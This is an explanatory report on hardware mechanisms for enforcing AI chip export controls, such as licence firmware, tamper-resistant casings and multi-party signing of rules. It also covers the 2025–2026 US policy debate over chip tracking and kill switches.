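Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that could run as firmware on existing chips. Each licence is a small file with a chip identifier, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature. Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's operations. The firmware works as follows:

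1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks the signature and the chip identifier, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

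Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last just under seven days. The chip can store several licences and switch from one to the next with hardly any interruption.

The chip needs a record of used licences that its owner can't reset. Petrie suggests fuses that the chip can burn only once, but it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses allow one licence every 18 days over five years, so each licence would have to last longer than his sample licence. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number and accept only a licence issued for that number. It would then need no permanent record, but it would have to request a licence every time it starts.

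The chip loses any unused allowance when it is turned off. Little is lost if an operator only turns off servers for repair. But if Meta had turned off every chip after each of the 466 interruptions in its Llama 3 run, 100 fuses would have lasted less than 12 days. Petrie and Aarne's distributed counter also requires every chip to be off before a new training run, so each run would use at least one licence per chip.

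### Clocks and cycle counters

Unlike a real-time clock, a cycle counter measures use rather than elapsed time. Suppose a regulator issues week-long licences and then decides to stop a company's chips. If the licences depend on a clock and each company gets only one licence at a time, the chips stop within a week. If they depend on a cycle counter, a chip that is idle half the time can keep working until two weeks have passed. An owner who has saved ten of Petrie's sample licences can use the chip for another 68 days, spread over any period.

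Petrie and Aarne warn that operators might secretly leave chips idle to save up allowance, and suggest requiring usage reports. Petrie proposes that a regulator issue new licences only after the chip has attested that it used the old ones. He still chose to measure the allowance in clock cycles, because all AI chips can count them. Many chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. If the readings disagree, the firmware would cancel the remaining allowance. The owner would lose a licence, but the chip wouldn't be damaged.

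A real-time clock has to keep running while the chip is off, so it needs its own power supply and protection against tampering. Such a clock suits rules that take effect on a fixed date. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence also specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules, and the guarantee processor blocks the chip if its version is older. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but must be delivered to the chips more often.

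Petrie estimated that it would take about three months to build a proof of concept and six months to build a more robust version. He expected the firmware to stop casual evasion but not an attacker with physical access and expensive equipment.

### Slowing a job and the mining limiter

A licence of this kind doesn't depend on what the chip computes, so Petrie thought it would probably be simpler than the limiter Nvidia introduced in 2021 to restrict cryptocurrency mining. That limiter was meant to recognise mining on certain gaming cards and slow it, while games ran at full speed. Miners eventually found ways around it.

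An interlock that slowed suspicious training would face the same problem, because the owner could measure the chip's speed and keep changing the job until the chip ran normally. Slowing the chip would also only delay a violation. At a tenth of normal speed, a forbidden 90-day run would still finish after 900 days, or sooner if the developer added chips.

Slowing the chip doesn't lose any of the developer's results, so it may suit a brief investigation of a doubtful alarm. It works less well when the chip is part of a large training run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, a single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others and is hard to find because it still works. The interlock should therefore notify the operator when it slows a chip, or engineers may spend hours looking for a hardware fault.

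### Checking before or during execution

Checking a job during the run gives the guarantee processor more information than checking it beforehand, but a violation continues until the check finishes.

If the interlock checks every ten minutes, a 90-day training run can't exceed its operation cap by more than 0.01 percent. But 3.2 terabytes of model weights can pass through a 100-gigabyte-a-second NIC in 32 seconds, so the interlock has to approve such a transfer before it starts.

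The interlock can also let the chip compute but hold back the result until the check passes. This works well for a finished model, because a ten-minute delay hardly matters after months of training. Delays matter more for the results that chips exchange at every training step. If a step takes 60 seconds and the check adds one second, the run takes about 1.7 percent longer.

### Failing open and failing closed

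A system fails open if work continues when the checking hardware breaks or loses contact, and fails closed if work stops. A system that enforces rules has to fail closed, or an owner could escape the rules by breaking the checking hardware. For verification, failing open may be enough, as long as the fault leaves a visible gap in the signed record that inspectors can ask about.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that fails closed at thousands of points within the chip. At each point, a small security block controls something the chip needs, such as the routing of data. Each block's usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on and rises only when the block receives a licence for a random number it has just generated. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie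 estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

Each of these blocks is also a new point of failure. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of chips would have at least one failed block. Designers would have to let a chip work around a few failed blocks without making it easier to unlock.

Failing closed also makes the chips depend on whoever issues the licences. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring new licences on a storage device. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be undamaged but permanently unusable. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

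Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which a chip without a valid licence falls back to a basic set of rules. It might still work in small clusters or run models that the authorities have approved as safe. A cloud company could keep an approved chatbot running but not start a large training run. However, nobody can force owners to update the fallback rules, so a flaw in them could remain for the life of the chip.

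### One blocked chip in a training run

Suppose 16,000 GPUs are training one model and save a checkpoint every hour. Half an hour after the last checkpoint, an interlock holds back data from one GPU.

1. The other GPUs finish their share of the step and wait for the missing data.
2. If a second check clears the GPU within a few minutes, the interlock releases the data and training continues.
3. Otherwise, the communication software times out and the job stops.
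4. The operator replaces the GPU's server with a spare.
5. The GPUs reconnect, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost half hour.

If waiting and restarting take ten minutes, all 16,000 GPUs lose 40 minutes to the block, or about 10,700 GPU-hours in total. If the second check succeeds after two minutes, they lose only about 530 GPU-hours.

Operators already follow a similar procedure when hardware fails. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers as spares. After a failure, the team replaced the server and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Larger clusters can take longer to reconnect, up to 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs according to a figure cited in *FFTrainer* (2025). ByteDance reduces the delay by keeping tested machines on standby. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), a three-month job on 9,600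 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and the rest were unexpected. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The run therefore lost less than 130 hours, an average of less than 17 minutes per interruption. If a false block took no longer than that, one a day would take up at most 1.2 percent of the training time.

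Operators could probably tolerate one false block a day across 16,000 chips, but keeping false blocks that rare would be difficult. Each chip could be wrongly blocked only once in 44 years on average. The power monitor that raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours is far from meeting this standard.

Larger clusters have less room for extra interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that ordinary synchronised training at that scale was productive only 44 percent of the time, with a ten-minute stall after each failure. The paper's method divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group goes offline while the others continue. This shortened the stall to three minutes and raised productive time to 80 percent. With this method, a false block would waste much less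 computing time, but a forbidden run would also continue after a block on one chip, so stopping it would require the interlocks in the other groups to act too.

Moving the job to a spare chip solves the problem if the first chip was broken or its licence had expired. If the job itself violated a rule, the spare's interlock will block it too, and automatic recovery software could restart the job again and again. The interlock therefore has to report that it blocked the chip deliberately.

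Some rules, such as a cap on the number of operations in a run, stop all 16,000 GPUs in the cluster at once. Meta reports that simultaneous changes in GPU activity can shift a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. Stopping the chips in stages would reduce this strain.

Warnings would save more work. *TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes unexpected crashes from interruptions the system knows about in advance. The guarantee processors can detect when a licence is about to expire or a count is nearing its cap, so they can warn the developer to save a checkpoint. If they detect signs that the run has already broken a rule, they could save an encrypted checkpoint and withhold the key until someone has settled the matter, so that an honest developer would lose only time.

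### After a false alarm

A developer whose permitted job has been blocked may have to choose between waiting and revealing trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer instead build a small, harmless job that triggers the same alarm. For instance, the monitor might classify an unusual sorting kernel as training. The developer could run this kernel on invented data and show the result to the check's maintainers, who could then correct the check and issue a signed update.

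The small job proves that the check can be wrong, but not that the blocked job was permitted. A dishonest developer could find a harmless job that triggers the alarm and use it to argue for releasing a forbidden one. The guarantee processor should therefore run the corrected check on the blocked job, or recompute more of it inside the secure enclosure, before releasing it.

Petrie and Aarne also propose having a language model examine the job's records on local, secure hardware. The developer would not have to show the records to anyone, but the model could make mistakes, and a cheater could design a job to mislead it. If automatic checks can't settle the question, Petrie and colleagues describe letting an inspector read the records in a controlled room under the developer's supervision. The inspector could take away only what they remember. Because this still discloses some information,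 it suits cases where a long block would harm the developer more than a limited leak.

### Keeping the chip dependent on the interlock

A block holds only if the chip can't work without the interlock. If the interlock is in a NIC and the owner can swap in an ordinary NIC, the blocked accelerator becomes useful again. The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* memo therefore requires that any attempt to bypass the check permanently disable the device.

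One way to create this dependence is to encrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware, and give the key only to the interlock. Petrie and Aarne point out that this may not stop a sophisticated attacker, because one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every device. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design avoid this weakness by doing part of the chip's work themselves, but they require a new chip. With existing chips, the interlock and the accelerator need a casing around them.

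| Casing | What happens when someone opens it | Does it need a battery? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | It shows lasting signs of entry | Probably not | The chip still works until inspectors notice |
| Tamper-responsive | Sensors trigger the erasure of keys or disable the chip | Yes, if it has to work without outside power | A false trigger can destroy a good chip |
| With a physically unclonable function | The device can no longer derive its secret key | No | It protects only what depends on the key |

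Tamper-evident casings are the easiest to build. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with cameras, which data centres usually already have. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. Attackers apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but it would be hard to defeat the seals on thousands of constantly watched devices.

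A tamper-responsive casing may contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone damages it. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light or unusual temperatures. In April 2025, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. No one had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. These products protect cryptographic processors, so engineers would have to adapt their casings to the size and heat of AI accelerators.

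A physically unclonable function derives a key from small physical differences between manufactured objects. If it measures the mesh in the casing, damage to the mesh changes the key, and the device can no longer sign certificates or decrypt its data. This works without power, but generating the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the function with active sensors.

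### Permanent disablement

A tamper-responsive casing can permanently disable the chip instead of only blocking it. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Capacitors, which would be fairly easy to add to existing designs, could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Thousands or millions of one-way switches inside the chip could irreversibly change its circuits, but the designer would have to include them from the start. The most experimental method uses nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, to destroy critical parts.

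A milder response erases the device's keys and data. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues also consider erasing the code a chip needs to start. This would make the chip unusable without damaging its circuits, so the manufacturer might be able to restore it. That is convenient after a false trigger, but less secure if an attacker can get a copy of the code.

If a chip with a licence loses power, it loses its allowance and needs a new one. For a destructive tamper response, the memo suggests a mechanism that power holds back, so that the chip destroys itself when the power fails. An attacker could not defeat this by draining the battery, but a flat battery in a warehouse would also destroy a good chip. The memo also suggests backup batteries and a power supply during shipping, similar to refrigerated transport.

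### Heat and repairs

Engineers can't simply seal an accelerator in a box, because a chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A rack of 72 chips could produce about 86 kilowatts.

The casing can run between the chip and its cooler, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat well. If the casing also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the casing. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the casing. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the casing could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

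The need for repairs limits how many chips can share a casing. In its list of unexpected interruptions, Meta attributes 268 to GPUs and their memory, or about 11 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 would have about eight faults a year, although a restart might fix some. Manufacturers could include spare GPUs, but a rack that stayed sealed for four years might need more than 30. Spares are easier to use in an NVL72, where all GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

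A separate casing for each chip makes repairs simpler, because the operator can replace the whole unit without opening it. An attacker would also have to open every casing separately. But each casing has to fit closely around a particular type of accelerator and its cooler, so the design takes longer and is harder to reuse. A casing around a whole rack is quicker to develop, but it has to be opened under supervision for every repair inside it.

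## Who decides when a chip is blocked

Whoever can sign the guarantee processor's firmware decides what the interlock blocks, because that firmware contains the rules. On a consumer device, the manufacturer usually holds the only signing key. Rival states would not give one company or government that power, so Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept new rules only if at least *k* of *n* listed parties sign them.

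### How a new rule reaches the chip

During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of the listed parties in the guarantee processor. When an owner loads an update, the processor checks it as follows:

1. It calculates a hash of the new firmware.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone who is not on the list, and any repeat signature from a party it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that party's public key.
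4. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode does not include rollback protection, but a device also needs it, based on a version number in secure memory. The signatures on an old version stay valid, so without rollback protection an owner could reload a lenient version that the parties approved years ago.

Neither check makes an owner install a new version. If the hardware only proves claims about past work, this doesn't matter, because each certificate shows which rules applied. To enforce rules, the parties can issue licences that require a minimum version, or they can let each version expire. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a lifetime of about three months, or one month for the first versions, which are likely to need quick fixes.

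Petrie and Aarne would also require different majorities for different changes. Three of five parties might be able to adjust a training cap within an agreed range, while a change to the whole system might need four. The lower number is safe only if the file that sets the cap can't change anything else. The list of signers needs particular protection because an update can change it too, and if three signatures were enough to change it, three parties could remove the other two and make all later decisions alone.

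### A 3-of-5 example

Governments A, B, C, D and E each hold one key, and a new rule needs three signatures. A, B and C want to lower the training cap from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. If all three sign, every device accepts the update, even though D and E object. If C changes its mind and joins D and E in refusing to sign, the update has only two signatures and fails, so blocking a rule also takes three governments.

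In general, a group can block an update if fewer than *k* parties remain outside it, so blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 parties. *International Security Applications* gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. In this example, *n* − *k* is two, but D and E can't stop the other three from signing.

| Signatures required | Fewest governments that can impose a rule | Fewest that can block one | Keys that can be lost before updates become impossible |
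|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Governments can have different numbers of votes. If A had three votes and the other four governments had one each, there would be seven in total. With five votes required, A could block any rule alone, because the others would have only four votes. A would need the support of two others to impose a rule.

*International Security Applications* predicts that major states will insist on a veto. Without one, a majority could write a rule that nominally applies to everyone but slows a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. It might do this over an unrelated political dispute, or to make a leading state share its technology. The paper's basic design therefore requires a signature from every approver, and only a few major states or blocs are approvers. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

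Requiring every government to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes the rules weaker and slower to change. The government least worried about a risk decides whether there is a rule against it, and each added approver makes a refusal more likely.

### When a rule expires without a successor

If each version of the rules has an expiry date and all five governments must sign the next one, any government can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Once the current version expires, every device locks. If E refused, its own devices would lock too, which is a strong deterrent unless E has secretly found a way around its interlocks. In that case, refusing would disable only its rivals' devices.

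To prevent this, the parties could require fewer signatures to extend the current version. If one signature is enough, no single government can cause a shutdown. But after all five have agreed on a stricter rule, E could secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres, and the chips there couldn't detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needs three signatures, three governments would have to act together to extend the old rule secretly or to force a shutdown. With only three approvers and a majority requirement, two could do either.

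Chips could prove remotely which version they run, though a state could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. *International Security Applications* also suggests keeping each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

The same report considers accepting the veto instead, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major state. This would be easier to accept if the veto covered only research chips, while chips that run finished models kept working under permanent basic rules.

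### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

Such permanent rules are called a baseline ruleset. They take effect when a licence or the current rules expire, and they limit what later rule-makers can block. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights and describe two kinds of permission.

One kind of permission covers any computation in a small cluster. The guarantee processors would have to confirm that the cluster has few chips and too little outside bandwidth to be part of a larger one. Banning small computations would achieve little, because a determined attacker can get enough ordinary hardware to run them.

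The other kind covers specific jobs of any size. Authorities sign a job, such as a common scientific simulation or a particular model run with particular safeguards, to certify that it is safe, and the chip accepts that signature permanently. In the 3-of-5 example, the other four governments together could not then stop D from running that job. If the authorities signed most popular models, many data centres could work without an operating licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

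Permanent approval is risky because people may not discover what a model can be used for until long after its release. If an approved model turns out to be good at finding security flaws in power stations, nobody can withdraw the approval. The parties also have to decide who may grant approvals, since a state that could approve its own jobs could exempt itself from the other rules.

Because nobody can force owners to update the baseline, a mistake in it can become a lasting loophole. For example, the baseline might allow clusters of up to 64 chips, and an owner might find a way to link several clusters without the processors detecting it. Withholding a licence wouldn't stop this, because the chip would then fall back to the same flawed baseline.

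Petrie and Aarne add that it is hard to decide how permissive the baseline should be. A generous baseline allows much of what the parties want to prevent, and a very restrictive one hardly protects owners. *International Security Applications* describes baseline rulesets as very difficult to build into early devices, so the first interlocks that enforce rules might not include them.

A simpler way to limit later rule-makers is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The parties could achieve this by making updates optional, because owners would then install only those that give them more freedom. But the parties couldn't tighten the rules if a new danger appeared, and owners could refuse updates that close loopholes.

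### The dispute over kill switches

The main objection is that a mechanism for stopping forbidden work can also stop permitted work. A government could withhold licences to put pressure on another country, and a saboteur could use stolen keys to block chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can exert great power over the chips with very little effort. Even a location rule lets the operator of the trusted landmarks block a particular chip by refusing to answer it. The chip could hide its identity when it contacts a landmark, but the operator might then refuse to answer any chip that does so.

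A public dispute about this began in 2025, over Nvidia's existing chips rather than flexHEG. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, proposals in the US Congress to track exported chips appear to have added to Chinese authorities' concerns about the security of Nvidia's processors. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. In Transformer's view, Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem because either could make foreign customers stop trusting its products. But the two are technically different, because locating a chip doesn't require the ability to turn it off.

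*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a column by a former member of Congress, bases its commercial case on the precedent of satellite export rules. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of these rules. The column warns that chip buyers could do the same, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

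The satellite case is reasonable evidence that buyers avoid products with burdensome conditions when they have an alternative. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence about kill switches, because the column attributes the openings for Chinese suppliers to earlier export controls. Buyers would probably worry more about a chip that a foreign government could turn off than about one it could locate, but neither example measures this.

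### What the flexHEG proposals offer in reply

One reply in *International Security Applications* is to let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. If five states can each issue licences, all five have to refuse before the chip stops. This is the *k* = 1 case of the earlier arithmetic. It protects owners well against coercion, but it also lets a single friendly government keep a violator's chips running.

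The problem is hardest when the chips belong to one of the five states. If that state can license its own chips, it has no reason to fear a foreign shutdown, but licences can't restrain it either. If it needs signatures from other states, they can restrain it by withholding them, but they can also withhold them in a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. No choice of *k* and *n* can both restrain the state and protect it from a foreign shutdown.

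Another reply is to use the hardware only for verification. The mechanism then can't stop anything, and an owner can refuse a demand for proof that they consider illegal, though they may face consequences for refusing. *International Security Applications* thinks that such an agreement would probably also be more stable, and uses a simple model to explain why. The model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1, of winning an AI race at 1.5, and of losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement first pays only if

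1.5 × 0.9 × *p* > 1

where *p* is the chance of winning after breaking it. The violator therefore needs a chance above 74 percent. With verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps *p* close to 50 percent. With enforced rules, a state that has secretly unlocked its chips can race ahead while its rivals' chips remain locked. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 56 percent is enough.

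Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which owners bind their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and can't cancel early. Two rivals could do this in stages, each binding a few more chips after the other does. If both agree that renewals are due well before the end date, a missed renewal gives the other side some warning. Nobody else can impose a rule on either of them, but neither is bound once the commitments expire.

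The broadest reply is that governments will control AI chips anyway if they come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that FlexHEG could make that control more private and more widely shared. This is plausible, but the hardware doesn't require a government to share control. An exporting country could put only its own key on the list, which would remove the protections that depend on several signatures.

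Signatures protect only against misuse of the official procedure. *International Security Applications* considers having each bloc build the casings for its rival's chips, since each would want a casing that the other can't defeat. It rejects this approach for the guarantee processor because the builder could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips. The builder could exploit such a flaw without a vote, so the owner's protection depends on the audits and on finding every flaw that matters.

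### Where American policy stood in December 2026

The US measures closest to becoming law were about locating chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a mechanism that shows whether the chips have been illegally diverted. A committee of the House of Representatives voted 42 to 0 for the bill on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. It estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

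In June 2026, the bill's Republican co-sponsor in the House offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, but would exempt chips inside the United States. One clause states that nothing in the amendment directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", though it does not expressly forbid a kill switch. Later reviews would have to study ways to prevent unauthorised use, and the department could then require stronger mechanisms.

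*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticised the March version as too lenient. That version extended the deadline from 180 days to one year, and it accepts "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for if they came at regular intervals.

On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the bill had changed very little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final package, so it was unclear whether the clause on kill switches had survived.

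The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

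Nvidia soon made the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. On 30 November, it announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the software as a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia had introduced it in 2025 to help customers monitor the condition of their chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* says it can show their approximate location. The announced requirement covers reporting on chips but not blocking them.

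The Commerce Department already restricts some uses of exported chips, but it does so before the sale. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a certain amount of remote computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as a control on what the data centre does. The department can refuse the licence, but the rule doesn't make a delivered chip check who is using it.

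The news site Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. This would address a gap in the Chip Security Act, which could reveal that a chip had been smuggled but not disable it. If a single American agency issued the licences, the system would concentrate power in the way that multi-party approval is meant to prevent. The licence check also wouldn't cover workloads, so a licensed chip could run any job.

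The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three flexHEG reports of 2025, which include designs for rules that block a chip based on what it computes. It is unclear whether any government requires this kind of blocking.
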